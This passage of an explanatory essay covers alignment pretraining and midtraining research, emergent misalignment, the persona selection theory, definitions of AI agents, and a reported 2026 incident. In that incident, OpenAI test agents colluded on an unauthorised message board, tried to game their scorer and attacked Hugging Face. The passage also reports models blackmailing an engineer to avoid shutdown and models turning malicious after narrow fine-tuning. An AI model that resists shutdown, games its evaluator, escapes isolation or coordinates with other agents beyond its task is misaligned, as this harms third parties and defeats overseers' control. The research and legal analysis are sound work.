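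oaoage lists Kaplan's three objections to a limit based on loss. It misses what reinforcement learning adds, and developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test. A limit would also push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The third objection is the most serious, because it means that the limit could add to the risk it was meant to control. A developer would leave pretraining where it was and train the model harder on rewards, which is the kind of training that the older theory of agents warned about.

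Kaplan proposed combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear than operations or perplexity. But they require a trained model, so a regulator who used them alone would lose the early warning that made compute attractive.

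## Researchers return to pretraining, 2025 and 2026

Pachocki and Kaplan disagreed about which stage of training makes a model capable. Researchers had also been arguing since the start of the year about which stage gives a model its values. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) observed that alignment research had concentrated on post-training, a focus that assumes pretraining produces "a relatively neutral substrate" to which values are added later.

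The text used to train language models contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A base model learns to predict all of it, and so learns how people expect an AI to behave. When a developer then tells the model to answer as an AI assistant, it may behave that way. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

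### Four models and 4,174 questions

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on about 50 billion more. The models differed in how much their training data discussed AI and how it portrayed AI. One was trained on the ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AIs choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

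The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, is always one that would help an AI pursue almost any goal. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents.

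The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions that no document had covered. It is less clear that the misaligned examples did harm. Random guessing would produce the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 51% may only mean that the model had no overall preference. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse, since it did better with most of that writing removed from its training data.

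All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of ranked answers. The difference in pretraining still affected their behaviour afterwards. Even with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included aligned examples.

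After post-training, the model given misaligned examples was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text, with or without the prompt. This is harder to explain, because if models simply became what they had read about, it should have been more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But bad examples don't always help, since they also found ways of adding misaligned documents that led to a lasting increase in misalignment.

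Their post-training was also fairly light. It left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which most leading developers now use, and its safety examples mainly covered toxic content and dangerous requests. Training directly on scenarios about deception and shutdown might have closed much of the gap. Training on the aligned documents lowered the finished models' average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

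### Removing knowledge and removing habits

For their ordinary model, Tice and colleagues started from a checkpoint made for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier study of dangerous knowledge by O'Brien and colleagues. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. Models trained on the filtered data remained ignorant of the subject even after substantial further training meant to teach it, but they could still use such information if it was in the prompt.

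Filtering suits this problem because a model can't recall a laboratory procedure that was not in its training data. Post-training usually teaches a model to withhold such a procedure, but anyone who can download the model may be able to reverse that training.

Bad behaviour is different because a model needs little specialised knowledge to lie. The model with most discussion of AI removed still chose the misaligned action on 31% of the questions that had matching documents, more than three times as often as the model given good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that their aligned documents often show an AI considering and rejecting a harmful option, whereas the filtered model had hardly read about AIs in high-stakes situations. They would still filter some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use these to work out when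 somebody is watching.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A 2025 experiment on post-training also sent researchers back to pretraining. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. In such experiments, models have said they want to harm people or take over the world.

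In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

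Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it can't describe a malicious character to the model. They inferred that training was perhaps drawing on something the model had already learned. Afterward, the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

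The researchers looked for this persona inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They trained it on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data and searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the behaviour most strongly. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

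The harmful examples in post-training caused the misalignment, but its breadth seems to come from what the model learned in pretraining. A developer who examined only the fine-tuning data would see bad advice about cars and have little reason to expect the model to suggest bank robbery. Further post-training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

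Later work complicated the link to pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the relevant features in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those stories did not reliably make them misaligned, but models did become misaligned when the researchers rewrote the same content as instructions and responses. Evidently, a model can be trained on stories about villains without behaving like them, and its behavior changes when training puts a villain's words into the assistant's answers.

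*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Those directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning began, but the experiment started from a model that had already been through post-training, so it can't show that pretraining created them. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which makes the method less useful for training data that mixes good lessons with bad ones.

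### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic in February, offers a theory that explains these results. In this theory, as in janus's "Simulators", a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues don't claim the theory is original. They aim to "articulate and name the idea" and discuss the evidence.

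The theory makes a prediction about any training example in which the Assistant responds to an input x with an output y. One asks what sort of character would say y in response to x, and expects training to make the Assistant more like that character. In its simplest form this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

Pretraining shapes the probability a model assigns to each possible Assistant character at the start of post-training. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to its being helpful, and suppose a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to slip an unrequested security hole into some code. After one such example, the probability of malice rises to about 17%, and after three, to about 99%. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic closely, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat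 too strong to treat fine-tuning purely as an update on evidence.

The formula also explains why a remedy called inoculation prompting works. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer would write it too, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. Models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that ask for it, do not become broadly misaligned. The theory also applies to odder results. After researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to state that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the nineteenth century might have.

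For developers, the theory implies that the character behind an answer matters as much as the answer. A company that wants to keep its assistant's instructions secret could train the assistant either to deny having any or to explain that it can't disclose them. The denial is a lie, so training on it should make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, citing the experiment by Tice and colleagues as evidence.

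One commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result about insecure code equally well. Careless programmers write most insecure code, so if training on such code had produced a merely careless assistant, the theory would also have seemed to succeed. This is a reasonable complaint about after-the-fact explanations, and new predictions would be better evidence. But the training examples do look worse than ordinary carelessness, because the response often inserts a security hole for no apparent reason. The bird names are also hard to explain any other way, since hardly anyone alive uses them.

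*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning can damage the model's ability to simulate characters, as well as shift the Assistant towards a darker one. To test this, the researchers asked models to answer questionnaires while role-playing a range of people, and compared the answers from before and after the fine-tuning.

### Whether characters explain everything

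Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying language model has no goals and works like a simulation engine, so making the character safe makes the product safe. At the other, the language model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. Between these extremes, training might produce a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a company rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, this mechanism might switch to whichever character a user finds hardest to leave, even if none of the characters wants to keep anyone talking.

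In one experiment that doesn't fit this account neatly, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had the model continue the user's words. Heads meant a pleasant probability exercise and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model was usually close to even. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote in the user's part of the conversation, where the Assistant isn't supposed to be speaking.

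Whether the theory stays accurate depends largely on reinforcement learning. Networks that began with random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a character learned from human text. Language models already have such characters, and Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse them because adapting an existing ability is easier than building one from nothing. In their view, the theory did not seem to become less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. But they think very large amounts of post-training could produce goals that belong to no character.

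Some commenters expect the theory to fail in another way, because reinforcement learning on long tasks may gradually distort the Assistant without replacing it. A model rewarded for finishing its work could come to accept convenient falsehoods while still describing itself as honest. It might also start gathering resources for its tasks and end up gathering them for their own sake. The resulting model would still have developed from the Assistant, but nobody could predict its behaviour from characters in the pretraining text. This seems a more serious challenge to the theory than hidden alien goals, because each small change would look like an ordinary product of training.

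### Teaching an assistant about itself

Anthropic looked at pretraining because, in a fictional test, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a difference between the safety training and the test. Nearly all the training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act by itself. In this unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what they call its "pretraining prior" and continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI.

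As one piece of evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained base models on stories about admirable AIs and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail. With a large, well-made collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the improvement in alignment lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

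But post-training data worked at least as well. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar tests, and the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. They got a comparable result from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. So even if pretraining caused the behaviour, a developer could correct most of it afterwards with well-chosen examples.

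*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for post-training. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models also improved on subjects outside the training, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. Research on emergent misalignment had already shown that post-training can worsen behaviour beyond the cases it covers, and this result shows that it can also improve it.

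Other researchers at OpenAI tested whether the documents from Tice and colleagues would help a stronger model. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, they trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, a second on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

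On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned documents did about equally well overall, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, OpenAI found no significant difference between the three copies' average scores.

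The misaligned documents helped again. Tice and colleagues had seen something similar in a much smaller model after their own post-training. Documents of either kind may teach a model what questions about AI safety are about, which gives later training clearer concepts to work with. If so, much of the benefit comes from the subject of the documents, and the behaviour of the AIs in them matters less than the idea of good and bad role models suggests.

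### How 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents of this kind still work when post-training is imperfect. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. The AI can follow a charter, which decides by qualifications and by whose turn it is, or pick the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, a model should have few existing opinions about it.

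Researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow their charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, so the dispatcher's motive was ambiguous. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy given the same fine-tuning, but midtrained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The midtraining documents determined how each model interpreted the ambiguous examples.

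The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the assistant picks a cheaper crew over the one the charter favors. The first model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as readily as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

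This is slightly less surprising than the figure of 2% suggests. By the formula above, an example that both kinds of dispatcher would produce is no evidence about which kind the Assistant is. The other 8,028 examples were all of this sort, so only the 164 were evidence, and all of them pointed towards profit. Even so, there was more than a thousand times as much text opposing them, and real post-training data could easily contain a few hundred examples that reward the wrong thing.

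Baines and colleagues also tested midtraining on rules that a developer describes but never demonstrates in fine-tuning, where it would be most valuable. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and the rate for a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the two clauses without demonstrating them. Both models learned the other five clauses fully from fine-tuning alone.

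Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a newer Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

These experiments used an artificial task, and most conditions had a single training run. Baines and colleagues accept that leading companies probably have better methods. Their results still fit much of the other evidence from 2026:

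- In their summary of the literature, Li and colleagues found that midtraining on a developer's specification for its model could shape how the model generalised from later alignment training. Cho and colleagues found benefits from midtraining on a constitution, but weaker ones when the model had to resist pressure.
- Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a small model compassion for animals. Documents brought it to 77% on their test, compared with 40% for questions and answers with similar content, though the documents also supplied far more text to learn from. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples.
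- O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a special quarantine mode, marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice in that mode. Outside it, the rate of risky advice was 21%, compared with 49% without the midtraining. But simple inoculation prompting worked better, and the result did not hold up reliably in a smaller and a larger model.

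The experiments differ most clearly on whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that it did, while the OpenAI and charter experiments found that it mostly faded. The kind of reinforcement learning may explain the difference. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents had described, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers and the charter experiment rewarded choices that fitted either motive. If so, the effects of midtraining last when later training rewards the same behaviour, and companies should worry most about the large share of modern training that rewards only success at a task.

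### Which stage settles which behaviour

The evidence favours pretraining as the stage for controlling a model's knowledge. Filtering the pretraining data can prevent a model from learning a hazardous subject, whereas post-training mostly trains it not to reveal what it has learned. Post-training is usually enough for a behaviour that a developer can demonstrate, as with the five clauses of the charter. When post-training examples contradict pretraining documents, the model tends to follow the examples.

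The text a model has read matters most in situations that post-training didn't cover. It gives the model an expectation of what an AI would do there, and it influences what the model infers from ambiguous examples. This role is important because developers can't foresee every situation. It is also where the evidence is least reassuring, since models that had only read about a rule followed it about half the time at best.

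Asking whether pretraining or post-training is responsible for a model's behavior is therefore a poor question, because neither stage has a fixed share of the responsibility. In the charter experiment, the same fine-tuning produced a rule-follower or a profit-seeker depending on the midtraining. When the midtraining was kept the same, the score was 90% or 13% depending on 164 fine-tuning examples. It does make sense to ask what happens when a developer changes one stage and keeps the other as it is. The experiment by Tice and colleagues answers a question of that kind, but only for the post-training they used.

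The charge against the field is partly right, because a base model isn't neutral. Two models that had read different things about AI still differed by 25 points after identical post-training. But researchers weren't necessarily wrong to concentrate on post-training. A company with a limited budget could reasonably prefer a method that removes most of a fault with 3 million tokens of conversation, wherever the fault came from.

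### Three names for one procedure

Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining in 2023, before researchers called such work "alignment pretraining". Alignment researchers borrowed the term "midtraining" from work on abilities such as mathematics and coding.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. Tice and colleagues generally count everything a model is trained on before post-training as pretraining data, including their midtraining documents. Kutasov and colleagues train base models on similar documents but call this "synthetic document fine-tuning", while Baines and colleagues call the same work alignment midtraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe their own midtraining as mechanically equivalent to synthetic document fine-tuning. Depending on the name used, the same procedure is classed as part of pretraining, a step after it, or a stage between pretraining and post-training.

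Kutasov and colleagues called the training after pretraining "fine-tuning" and still traced blackmail by AI models to the pretraining prior. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that such names influence research. If they did, researchers who used the term should have been slower to suspect pretraining.

Cost seems to have mattered more than the name. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The team used tools and data from open-source projects, and other organisations gave it access to a supercomputer. It found that adding the aligned documents only in the last tenth of training, or even just after training, gave most of the benefit. The later midtraining studies described here worked at that cheaper stage, starting from existing pretrained models. Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models, and the smaller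 groups used models that other developers had released. The word "pretraining" had not changed since 2023, but small groups could now experiment much more easily on the stage just after pretraining.

Tice and colleagues say their study would not have existed without a few essays, including "Simulators". That essay was partly an attempt to supply a missing word, so its influence is some evidence that a new name can lead to new experiments. But it also argued at length about what base models are, and the researchers don't say in their thanks whether the name or the argument influenced them.

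## The word "agent" returns, 2023 to 2026

Pretraining and post-training both change a model's parameters. From 2023, developers also made their products more capable by changing the software around the model, and they called the result an "agent".

To build an agent, a developer writes a program that runs a trained model in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as web search or a command line. The model responds in text, which can include requests to use a tool. The program carries out each request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model reports that it has finished or the program stops the loop. Many agents also have a memory, often files that the program saves and shows to the model later. An agent's permissions are the accounts, files and networks that its tools can reach.

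A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model with identical parameters. In the terms Sun and colleagues proposed, an agent is therefore a system, and much of what makes it an agent is outside the model.

### Definitions without a reward

In the older theory, an agent's behaviour came from the reward it maximised. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning uses "agent" for the learner and decision-maker and "environment" for everything outside it.

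Current definitions of "agent" leave out reward. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide, uses the word only for systems in which the model directs the process and the use of tools. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the steps in advance. In a January 2026 request for public comments, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation described an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools to take discretionary actions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes an agent as a system that plans and executes multi-step tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment "with relatively little human intervention during execution".

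These definitions differ on some cases. An assistant that chooses its own steps but asks for approval before each one is an agent by Anthropic's definition and probably not by the World Internet Conference's. But all three put the tools inside the agent or close to it, whereas Sutton and Barto would have put them in the environment. None of the three definitions implies that a formula could predict the system's behaviour.

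In ordinary use, the word is even looser. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, argue for precise vocabulary in legislation, yet their own list of technologies puts personalised pricing software under both "agentic AI systems" and automated decisions.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoided a yes-or-no definition. Writing less than three months after ChatGPT's release, they named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

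- underspecification: people can give it a goal without specifying how to reach it
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between
- goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another, or look far ahead

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the person no longer decides which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues would not call a factory robot an agent, even though it can run for a long time without an operator, because it affects only the product it is making.

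"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023) deliberately uses the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. It also notes that reinforcement learning isn't the only way to build an agent, since researchers had already used foundation models for planning. Of the characteristics it lists, only goal-directedness still resembles the older theory, and even that only requires a system to act as if it had an objective.

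### What a test of the model leaves out

Developers often test a model by giving it prompts and grading the answers. If the model makes a harmful mistake in one answer out of a hundred, an agent that takes a hundred steps has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent. The damage a mistake can do depends on the agent's permissions. An email assistant that can read the inbox but not send email may misread a private message, but it can't forward the message to a stranger.

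Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more general argument, mainly about misuse, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* in March 2024. A phishing email looks like any other email, because the malicious part is in the attachment or on the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write all emails. Most questions that a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could help with disinformation, by summarising true stories that somebody else then puts in a misleading context.

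Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They thought the belief that a model itself could be made safe had lasted because it would suit everybody if it were true. A company could then establish that a model was safe enough to release, and courts could hold it liable if the guarantee failed.

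Agents weaken the argument in one respect, because an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has context that a chatbot lacks, and so is better able to refuse. An attacker could still split the work among several agents so that each part looks harmless.

The essay allows exceptions, including child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, where the output is a problem however it is used. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes a similar division. Traditional safety engineers study a self-driving car with particular roads, speed limits and weather in mind, which the paper calls downstream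 safety. Researchers working on large language models more often study upstream safety, which covers matters that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

O'Keefe's position seems right, particularly for models that anyone can download. The person who downloads a model also builds the system around it and can leave out every safeguard, so only protections in the model's parameters are sure to remain. When a company runs an agent on its own computers, changing the agent's permissions is often easier than changing its parameters.

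### Who answers for an agent

One objection to calling software an agent is that it may excuse the people behind it. Chan and colleagues cited critics who call AI agency a myth that hides human decisions and badly paid human labour. They agreed that these get hidden, but replied that calling a machine an agent doesn't transfer responsibility to it. In economics, an agent acts for a principal, who delegates a task without explaining how to do it. An employer, for example, can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also thought that people who rule out agency in machines will fail to notice when they are giving up their own.

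This still leaves open which people are responsible when one company trains the model and another builds on it. In the AlienChat dispute, the Shanghai court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model, because it found that their additions had elicited the obscene text. AlienChat was a companion chatbot and not much of an agent, but the same reasoning would apply to a firm that takes another company's model and gives it tools and a company credit card.

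The same reasoning can leave a flaw in the model unaddressed. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, although the model may still have contained the data. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from as many as three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so Clearview's argument may have had little effect.

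### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises to evaluate several of its models. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

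The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. They were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the attack reached five customer datasets, one database and some internal credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that unauthorised changes to its software had reached users.

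The older theory of agents explains part of this well. An agent that tampers with its scorer resembles the cleaning robot that disables its camera. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, at first read the case as textbook reward hacking. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he argues that reward hacking describes the motive but not what it led to.

An organisation grew out of it. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the group, even though doing so could have made them fail their own tasks. An agent that maximised only its own score would not obviously do that, although some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify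 them anyway and so had little to lose.

A test of one agent can't show the effect of running many. If one run in 10,000 starts a message board, a tester who watches a hundred runs will almost certainly see nothing. Among 30,000 runs, the chance that at least one starts a board is about 95%, and the other agents then only have to find it. More than 50 had found the main board within a few hours.

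METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material in over a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine earlier incidents during training. Küsters, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that OpenAI had already found such a board, reset it and fixed the weaknesses that had made it possible. A model that was still running, and whose training data included the agents' messages, rebuilt the board within two days. On this account, the behaviour came from the training data as well as from a badly sealed environment.

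The two sides in the resulting lawsuit describe the source of the attack differently. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", by agents "running on experimental versions" of the company's models. The attorney general dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them without the safeguards of its public products, with too little oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

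In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson spoke of "misaligned model activity" and of a challenge that every major AI company has identified. That wording places the fault in the model and makes it a problem for the whole field, whereas California blames one company's decisions about testing. Both accounts can be accurate, since a model that tends to cheat does much less harm in an environment it can't leave. The complaint uses the word "agents" throughout its opening pages and still holds OpenAI responsible, which gives some support to Chan and colleagues' view that the word is compatible with human responsibility.

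### Agents in law

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system largely covers them. It describes a machine that operates with some autonomy and infers, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions to a few sources, chiefly the OECD's work and Russell and Norvig's textbook, so the legal term "AI system" describes, to a large extent, what the textbook calls an agent.

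An agent therefore comes under the Act's rules for systems as well as those for the general-purpose model usually inside it. An agent that screens job applicants will be high-risk, unlike one that books restaurants, but some duties apply to both. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that, under the transparency rules in force since August 2026, certain systems must tell people they are interacting with AI.

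This arrangement barely covers permissions or interactions between agents. If two companies' agents each behave acceptably alone but do damage together, each system has a provider under the Act, but the combination has no clear provider.

American work on standards has addressed agents more directly. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked how to secure agent systems, and in February it announced a standards initiative for agents. These are steps towards voluntary standards and impose no duties.

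### Rules that wait for a release

Product laws mostly apply from the moment a company sells something, since a faulty toaster can't hurt the public before it leaves the factory. AI companies use their models long before they sell them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Some models never leave the company, and an agent with an internet connection can do harm from inside the company.

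Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers such internal use. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that runs an agent in its Dublin office would seem to be covered. One that runs it only in San Francisco would be covered only if another provision applied, such as the one on output used in the EU. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, though one recital extends this to models that a provider builds into its own system and puts into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A company whose agents write most of its code might have trouble claiming that exemption.

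Two further exceptions could remove much of what remains. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems made and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product is sold or put into service. Pistillo proposes reading the provisions together, so that the Act covers internal use unless its only purpose is scientific research, but testing before internal use falls outside the Act.

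The EU's code of practice goes further, but only for models that the Act covers. Signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using it only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also describe how they have used the model to develop or oversee other models. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

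California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. For a company that uses its strongest models mostly internally, these requirements are more useful than rules that apply only once a model is sold.

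### Which rules covered the July attack

The table applies these rules to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Rule | When it applies | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The provider has placed the model on the EU market | OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible |
| AI Act, systems | Somebody sells the system or puts it into service | OpenAI was still testing |
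| SB 53, internal use | A large developer uses a frontier model itself | Covered, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations |
| SB 53, incident reports | A listed kind of critical safety incident occurs | Arguable |
| California's nuisance and unfair-competition laws | A business endangers or misleads the public | The basis of the state's lawsuit |

Küsters concludes that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, obliges a company whose model carries systemic risk to tell the AI Office promptly about any serious incident, but that duty begins when the model reaches the market. His conclusion is strongest for the unreleased model. The argument for an exemption would be weaker for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market.

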